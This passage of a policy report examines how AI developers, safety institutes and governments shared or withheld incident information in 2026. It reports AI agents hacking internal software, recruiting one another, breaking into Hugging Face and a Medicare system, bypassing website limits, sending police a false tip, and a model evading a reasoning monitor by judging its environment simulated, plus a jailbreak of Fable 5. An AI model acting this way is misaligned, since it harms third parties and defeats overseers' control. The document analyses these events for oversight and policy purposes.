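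Australia's institute belongs to the Network, and OpenAI has agreements with the American and British institutes. A direct call to the Australian institute could have saved several days. The released documents show that the institute instead learned of the breach through its own government, at about the same time as the prime minister's staff.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it |
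|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | Hugging Face found it independently by July 16 | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | No date published | After August |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 | By August 4 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

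### Who carried the warnings

OpenAI's public announcement was the only warning that visibly changed another developer's behaviour. Anthropic began its review two days later and named the announcement as the reason. This is better evidence of influence than most of what the FMF has published, because both the dates and Anthropic's stated reason are known. The warning let Anthropic find break-ins that had happened months before and alert the victims.

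Neither the FMF nor the Network is known to have passed on any of these warnings. OpenAI named JFrog, Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike as outside groups it had worked with, and Anthropic credited Irregular and METR. FMF members may have exchanged more in private, particularly after July 21. But Anthropic would have had less need to publicly urge other laboratories to search their own records if all six members had already agreed to do so.

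The FMF's agreement could have covered the earlier signs, because it allows members to share what they learn about models acting autonomously. By late June, OpenAI's agents were hacking its internal software and passing one another instructions. But the people in charge of OpenAI's incident response had not understood what the agents' notes meant, so they could not warn rivals about the danger. OpenAI did recognise an ordinary software flaw it found on July 5, and the software's maker heard about it within a day. Security staff have had decades to develop a routine for reporting such flaws, but they had none for reporting agents that recruit one another.

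An earlier warning would have helped AISI most. If OpenAI had described the May events to AISI in June, the institute would have had more than a month to reconsider open internet access. Anthropic could also have started its search sooner, although its January and April incidents were already over.

Much of what organisations did share went through outside specialists. Irregular built tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR examined OpenAI's incident, agreed to investigate Anthropic's, and was discussing a review with AISI. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. An investigator who has studied all three cases could notice a pattern that each organisation would miss, though confidentiality may limit what METR can pass on.

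### Similar changes at different times

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened internet access during tests and added monitoring, which could look like the result of a common plan.

| Organisation | Internet access during tests | Monitoring | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Initially denied all outbound access to research workloads, then began limiting it to approved destinations | Expanded automated checks of models' reasoning, with alerts to staff around the clock | Separate virtual machines for risky code and tools to shut down tests quickly |
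| Anthropic | Stopped hacking tests in July and cut live web access for all internal evaluations in October | Added live monitors that can block an action | Requirements for contractors that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards |
| AISI | Began building finer controls into its simulated networks and requiring a reason for internet access | Began introducing monitoring that works while a test runs | Checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route |

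The timing suggests that each organisation acted mainly on its own discoveries. OpenAI closed off its research environment on July 20, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests three days later, and AISI acted after its own alarm on July 28. Anthropic did not cut live web access for all internal evaluations until October, after it had found Claude submitting real forms and working around websites' restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

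If the companies had agreed on a common rule in August, Anthropic would probably have made this change then. An Anthropic spokesperson said that month that the field needed "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FMF exists to provide something close to that. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which Nvidia's alliance proposed the same week, was still a draft.

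The companies did learn from one another's published accounts. Anthropic built new tests from its own incidents and others', including one inspired by part of the Hugging Face attack. A developer that had kept its incident secret could not have helped anyone else write such a test. In a simulation of Anthropic's own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

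OpenAI's main remedy is a system that monitors its models' reasoning, and the company reported that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. When Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Each company was testing its system against attacks it already knew about, which is easier than catching a new one. OpenAI has not said whether it changed anything because of Anthropic's result.

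One change was visible to investors and customers. In August OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, then released the model in September. The delay followed an attack that made headlines and brought letters from Congress.

### New promises and demands for rules

Before six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September, an executive order in June had set up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026). The June arrangement would not have covered the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

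In October the US government's AI task force said that developers must report incidents. Companies may find this demand hard to ignore, but Fortune (2026) had reported a month earlier that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents. In guidance issued the same month, NIST and its partners asked only for voluntary reports.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

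In the Paris Call of November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and governments including France and Canada promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A company that waited as long as OpenAI did over Medicare could therefore still claim to have kept the promise. A 15-day limit starting on August 12, when OpenAI had already documented the breach, would have expired two weeks before the company sent its email.

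In October, about 400 scientists called for an international registry of serious incidents. It could show, for example, how long companies typically take to warn a victim, which outsiders can now learn only if companies choose to publish it. The registry would still contain only incidents that companies had noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and found it only because it was preparing documents for an outside investigator.

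Anthropic's disclosure is one argument for relying on voluntary measures. No American law obliged the company to search old transcripts, and it could have kept quiet about break-ins that the victims had not detected. It published within a week of finding them, before it fully understood them, and later corrected its account. A legal duty to report every incident might discourage companies from looking so hard, or lead their lawyers to delay publication until they were certain of every fact. OpenAI also disclosed much that embarrassed it, including the alarms its staff had misjudged.

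Critics can cite the same months as evidence that companies choose what to disclose and when. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and "mandatory disclosure of security incidents," according to The National (2026). In August he asked OpenAI to publish its logs and explain its timeline by August 24 (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). According to a September 7 report in Fortune, his colleague Pat Ryan wrote that he and Casar had also asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for nearly four weeks, and it emailed Australia three days later.

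OpenAI published more cases in batches, and by October 16 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The evidence suggests that voluntary measures worked fairly well once an incident was public and several organisations were under scrutiny, but did much less to ensure that victims heard promptly about incidents nobody else had noticed. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after finding the first three break-ins, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. With no common deadline, how quickly victims were warned depended on which company's model had caused the damage. A reporting law could fix that, but it would not have helped OpenAI's staff understand the warning signs in June.

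### The cryptography statement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods so that attackers cannot use them.

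The US government was able to act before the public knew about the weaknesses. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

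The disclosure followed the usual practice in computer security. It led both companies to bring forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, and they announced this together. The legal and commercial obstacles to cooperation did not stop them this time.

The information reportedly went directly from the companies to the US government and from there to Britain, and the FMF and the Network had no known role. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The weaknesses were in mathematics that everyone uses, so neither company had to admit a fault in its own product or reveal a failure to control its models. A replacement already existed, and both companies had the same reason to adopt it.

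## When governments restrict what is shared

The cryptography findings reached Britain because the United States chose to pass them on. In three earlier cases in 2026, the US government instead limited who could use a model, test it or read about it.

| Episode | Dates | Legal form | Reason offered | Who lost what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to CAISI's model assessments | Reported June 9, still in effect in November | An instruction from officials, with no published order | The government was putting an executive order into effect | The public and outside researchers lost reports on what models can do |
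| Export order on two Anthropic models | June 12 to June 30 | A Commerce Department letter under export law | National security, without details | Foreign nationals lost access by order, and every other customer lost it in practice |
| Request to withhold new models from AISI | Reported September 24, reversed by October 12 | A request | US agencies should review the models and secure American systems first | AISI lost early access to at least one model |

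### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this on June 9, citing unnamed people, and Hindustan Times also ran the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. It may also have kept privately warning companies about weaknesses, but the publicly known warnings date from 2025.

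The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 could affect developers more than the halt did. It set up the voluntary scheme under which companies show the government their models before release, and told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. In a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, the Republican senator Budd (2026) pointed out that the NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit a model and learn little about its weaknesses, whereas CAISI's agreements were meant to help companies improve their products.

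Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control testing. White House officials had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI had its own reasons, since it had worked with CAISI for years and security officials might be quicker than CAISI to slow a release.

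The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the halt had been only a pause while officials wrote the rules, CAISI could have resumed publishing then. In November, AP still reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre also had no permanent director, and two former officials told AP that the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

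The centre continued to publish advice. In November, after the October guidance on incidents, it asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives people doing a task. The government still advised developers on how to test models, but it mostly did not share its own results.

The main known exception is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The American government does not appear to have explained why it allowed this one, but one likely reason is that Kimi K3 is Chinese. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, reminded the Commerce Department in August. The assessment also revealed little about American companies, because CAISI reported results for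 the leading American models without naming them. A warning was urgent because Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, and AISI could presumably have published its own results if the Americans had refused.

The Action Plan does not fully explain the exception. It called for evaluations of Chinese propaganda and censorship, but the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, and Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on manipulated content. Officials had also held back results before June. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally".

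### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected users. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

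Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

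The order's legal basis was weak in at least two places. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. The department could argue that remote use is enough to distill a model. But its rules allow companies to give foreign nationals in the United States the finished version of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department lifted the order a week later, which may leave the courts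 little reason to settle the question.

Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

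Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI does such work, according to S&P Global (2026). Because CAISI was not publishing its assessments of American models, outsiders could not check the government's account against Anthropic's.

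The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House shortly before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the FMF, whose agreement exists partly so that members can share jailbreaks. If the report is right, one member took its concerns about another's models to the White House, though Amazon may have warned Anthropic as well. Even so, companies now have a new reason to be careful about describing their own weaknesses to rivals, since a narrow jailbreak can lead to a company losing its main product for weeks.

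On June 26 Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

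The reporting condition made it hard for Anthropic to refuse to share, but only the US government would receive the reports. Using Fable 5 to attack a bank would clearly count as malicious activity. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have to report an agent that broke into a system without being asked to.

The shutdown may also have led to a shared standard. By the G7 summit in mid-June, the company and the White House were working on a way to judge the severity of flaws in AI models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic published its draft scale for jailbreaks in July, and the FMF published a similar draft in November. The argument over how much one narrow jailbreak should matter had given developers a reason to want agreed severity ratings.

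On June 26, at the administration's request but without a formal order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but the company complied and released the model on July 9. By contrast, no company is known to have held back a release because of an institute's findings. In July, Kessler offered one explanation for OpenAI's compliance, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

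### AISI's early access

On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. AISI had always taken part in testing Anthropic's models before release but did not get access this time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

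The likely reason, which Politico reported on September 24, is that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

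The request had no known legal force, but refusing it risked angering a government that had shut down a product three months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story, Anthropic had said when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the government to give more domestic and international partners access.

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to assess. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. OpenAI may have given the model to US testers early enough for both governments to examine it, or the government may not have applied the policy consistently. Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI has acknowledged missing.

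On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit reported this as a reversal of American policy and, citing The Telegraph, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it. According to The Indian Express, the only model Narayan named as being tested by AISI was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing new models with AISI. AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but there is less evidence that Anthropic has resumed sharing.

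### Should Americans test first?

The US government has a reasonable case for seeing American models first. If a new model can find flaws in hospital or banking software, each additional group with access is another possible source of a leak, and the government wants time to protect the systems it is responsible for. The cryptography disclosure in December followed this order without excluding Britain. Testing can also do damage, as AISI's July incident showed. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents, so the risk is a reason for everyone to test more carefully rather than a reason to exclude the British.

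Officials also have good reason to keep some findings secret, such as working jailbreaks. CAISI's assessments are less dangerous because they mostly report scores, not methods, although criminals could still use a high score to choose which model to try. Budd argued that publishing the assessments helps outside researchers and warns businesses away from insecure Chinese models. CAISI could have kept jailbreak details private without stopping nearly all its assessments.

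The restrictions also left fewer independent testers. AISI found serious jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, so without AISI's testing, a company could release a model with weaknesses nobody has noticed. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP. If only CAISI tests a model and cannot publish the result, the public has to rely on the developer's account and on any private testers the developer chooses.

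Allies also had no time to prepare for the export order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and non-American institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. In an August 3 letter to the administration, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five senators also warned that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one, which would be harder for American or British officials to influence.

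Much of this disagreement is about process. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases if the law set out a transparent procedure based on technical facts. The senators wanted published criteria and a chance for companies to respond to the evidence. The United States could meet both demands and still review models first. A fixed review period, with a promise to let allied institutes test afterwards, would meet most of the government's stated aims and help those institutes plan their testing.

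### What the Network could not protect

While Britain was coordinating the Network, the government of the United States, another member, asked companies to withhold models from AISI. The Network's founding statement is non-binding and gives members no right to test anything. A British minister appears to have settled the matter directly with the US government, and the other members are not known to have been involved.

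AISI was probably better protected against losing access to models than any other institute without a major domestic developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. AISI had the most money and years of relationships with the companies, yet it lost early access to a model. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Kenya or Singapore would have less influence in Washington than Britain does.

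The EU AI Office has a stronger position because it has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. RUSI noted that companies are reluctant to give the office access voluntarily because it is a regulator. Its powers might also be of little use for a model like Mythos 5.1 if the developer does not offer the model in Europe.

The Network's joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download, and a government cannot easily take these back from testers who already have them. Members can therefore keep comparing methods whatever the US government decides. But the strongest American models are available only through their developers, so members may become good at testing models that matter less for security.

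Nobody can say how much these interruptions affected safety. The export order lasted 18 days, and only about six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. There is no public count of attacks that the order prevented or of weaknesses that AISI would have found. Serious harm from a missed weakness might take months to appear, so a short period without any would prove very little. CAISI's reports have been halted for much longer, but before the halt nobody had measured whether they changed what developers did.

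AISI could still provide some evidence of whether the lost access mattered by testing the released version of Mythos 5.1. If it quickly found a serious jailbreak that American testers had missed, that would suggest the access had mattered, at least for that model. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because Anthropic may have improved its safeguards since September.

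## What outside assessments show about company practice over time

AISI learns about a model by attacking it, and can do so only while a company or government gives it access. Other groups score companies on what they publish. These groups cover many developers that the institutes rarely test, including several outside the FMF, and some repeat their assessments, which makes it possible to look for change over time.

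Four of these assessments deal with security or sharing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against promises they made to the US government. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' published safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored such policies against standards from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The newest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies.

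| Assessment | Companies | Evidence | Rubric | Security of model weights | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 that made promises to the White House | Companies' own publications up to December 31, 2024 | 30 yes-or-no questions | Average 17 per cent | Average 53 per cent |
| METR | 12 with published safety policies | The policies, as of December 2025 | Whether each of nine elements appears, without scores | 11 of 12 cover it | Not compared |
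| Stelling and colleagues | 12 with published safety policies | The policies | 65 weighted criteria | Part of "risk treatment", where the median was 21 per cent | Not a separate category |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Public documents and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 | 37 indicators, graded by experts | Not assessed | B+ to D- |

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration, including to protect their unreleased model weights and to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 questions, using the White House's wording, and gave a company a point only if it had published evidence of the practice. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled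 the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six FMF members took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This is the clearest published statistical link between FMF membership and what companies do.

FMF members also scored much higher than other companies on the security of model weights, though nearly every company did badly. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company described how it protects its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who need it. FMF members averaged 44 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests, Amazon and Google met one, and Meta met none. The other ten companies averaged zero or 10 per cent, depending on which of two conflicting scores for Palantir is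 correct.

The sharing scores should be treated with more caution, because they partly reflect FMF membership itself. One question was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and seven companies got the point, largely because they belonged to the FMF. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with governments, because of their agreements with the American institute. FMF members average 83 per cent on the four sharing questions and the other companies 35 per cent, but some of that gap comes from the question about forum membership.

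That circularity explains little of the overall gap. Without the two questions about sharing with other companies, the members would still average about 73 per cent and the others about 42 per cent.

The evidence ends three months before the FMF announced its sharing agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused the members' lead. The FMF's earlier briefs and workshops might have contributed, but so might whatever led those companies to act early. All six FMF members are among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, but one small company is not enough to show whether early signing or membership mattered more.

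Companies also judged themselves generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because the promise concerned information beyond what was already public. They recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they have done to meet them.

### Letter grades and weaker pledges

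The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. All four belong to the FMF. The other FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, were not in the index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the four FMF members average about 2.1 and the other five companies about 0.6.

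The index cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its grades for information sharing cover much more than security. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, has signed various codes, and answered the institute's own survey. Only one concerns reporting incidents to governments and other companies. For that indicator, the experts received the same paragraph about the FMF's agreement as evidence for all four FMF members, with a note that the FMF had not revealed which firms had shared what. The researchers found no information for xAI and Mistral. The evidence for the three Chinese companies described their legal duty to report unlawful content to the authorities.

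The experts gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing, its highest grade in any category. But OpenAI also told the institute in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and this answer turned out to be more informative than the grades. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Medicare breach and OpenAI's slow disclosure of it, so the grades did not take either into account.

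Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, and the other two members' grades did not change. Among the non-members in both editions, the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and Alibaba's stayed the same. The members' grades therefore held up somewhat better, but xAI's fell in the same edition in which it failed to answer the survey for the first time, and the institute had also added indicators for harmful incidents and military work. The grades predate the discovery of the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, so they do not show how companies responded.

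The index also recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous, and that some had made their response depend on what competitors do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation steadily raises standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the change as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed the pattern in late 2025 and complained that companies did not always publish a justification for their revisions, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

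Meta's revision weakened its policy in one way and strengthened it in another. In the first version, Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the danger could not be reduced, it would "stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. In the same passage of the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only to take the listed measures. But Meta also lowered its threshold for counting a model as dangerous, from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to one that would "substantially contribute" to it.

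Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a world where the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". That is a fair argument for developers to agree on pauses together, and the FMF would be a natural place to discuss it. But antitrust law makes such an agreement much riskier than exchanging jailbreaks, and the companies loosened their pledges separately.

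### Following one indicator over time

A published security standard for model weights is a useful indicator because protecting weights is central to the FMF's work and METR checked for such standards more than once. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) found that three of the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul safety commitments had detailed policies. All three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had promised to secure their weights. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, and eleven of those policies covered the security of weights.

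The original sixteen signatories allow a fairer comparison because they had all promised to publish a policy. Six of them are FMF members.

| Original Seoul signatories | With a published weight-security standard, August 2024 | With one, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six FMF members | 3 (50 per cent) | 6 (100 per cent) | +50 points |
| Ten other companies | 0 | 3 (30 per cent) | +30 points |

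The members gained 20 points more than the three other companies, Cohere, G42 and xAI. This simple difference-in-differences estimate removes any advantage the members already had in August 2024, but it is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. The second group has ten companies, so 20 points amounts to two of them. Nvidia, which was not an original signatory, published a standard too, and counting it would cut the members' advantage to about 14 points.

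The timing again rules out the sharing agreement as the main cause. The March 2025 edition from METR (2025) already covered twelve policies, as many as the December edition. The FMF also announced its agreement in March, so most companies had written their policies before they could have learned anything through it. The Seoul commitments are a more likely cause, since they included producing this kind of document.

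Still, all six FMF members kept their promise to publish a policy, while only four of the other ten did. One of those four was the South Korean company Naver, whose policy did not cover the security of its model weights. The FMF may have helped by bringing together staff who were writing similar documents. It is just as possible that the companies that joined the FMF were the ones most likely to keep the promise anyway.

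Counting standards treats a sentence and a detailed programme as equal. The texts that METR collected differ greatly:

| Company | FMF member | What it says about protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | For its more dangerous models, protection against most attackers, including criminal groups and its own staff, with independent testing |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Numbered security levels that rise with a model's abilities |
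| Meta | Yes | For its most dangerous models, access for a few experts and protection as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | No | Protection, already in place, against theft by "a motivated non-state actor" |
| G42 | No | Four levels, the highest meant to resist theft backed by a state |
| Nvidia | No | For frontier models, access at first only for essential staff, with "rigorous security protocols" |

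FMF members' standards tend to be more detailed than non-members', but the two groups overlap. G42, a non-member from the United Arab Emirates, is more specific about attackers than Meta, a member. xAI, also a non-member, described defences against distillation months before reporters learned that FMF members were cooperating on such defences. Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up outside the FMF, both based their approach on a RAND study of how to secure model weights. Companies can end up with similar practices because they read the same public research.

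Google DeepMind's standard also makes an unusually direct case for cooperation. It recommends a very high level of security for models that could automate its own AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt that level. A company that pays for such protection alone gains little if thieves can steal a similar model from a rival. The FMF could help its members adopt the level together, but it has not announced that they have.

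The lack of a standard matters little for some developers. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index let anyone download many of their models, so nobody needs to steal those models' weights. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported Mistral's complaint that the index does not suit its approach. The complaint is reasonable on this point, although these companies still have unreleased models to protect, and someone could tamper with their models during training.

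### Other reasons members might score higher

Because of the FMF's entry requirements, its members should score well on such measures even if the FMF does nothing. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, only two months after the FMF's launch and eighteen months before the sharing agreement. Wealth alone does not explain the scores, since Apple and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world and scored 13 and 50 per cent on the White House promises. Advanced general-purpose models are central to the members' plans, which sets them apart and also gives them more to publish about model safety.

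Legislation is an increasingly strong alternative explanation for changes in company practice. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law took effect in January 2026, so a standard published by a large developer after that date is weak evidence of the FMF's influence.

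The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for adequate protection of models throughout their life. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatures do not follow FMF membership exactly, so it is possible to sort the nine companies by both and compare the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave their safety frameworks:

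| | Signed the code | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| FMF members | Anthropic B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C | Meta C- |
| Other companies | xAI D (signed only the safety and security chapter), Mistral F | Z.ai D-, Alibaba Cloud D-, DeepSeek F |

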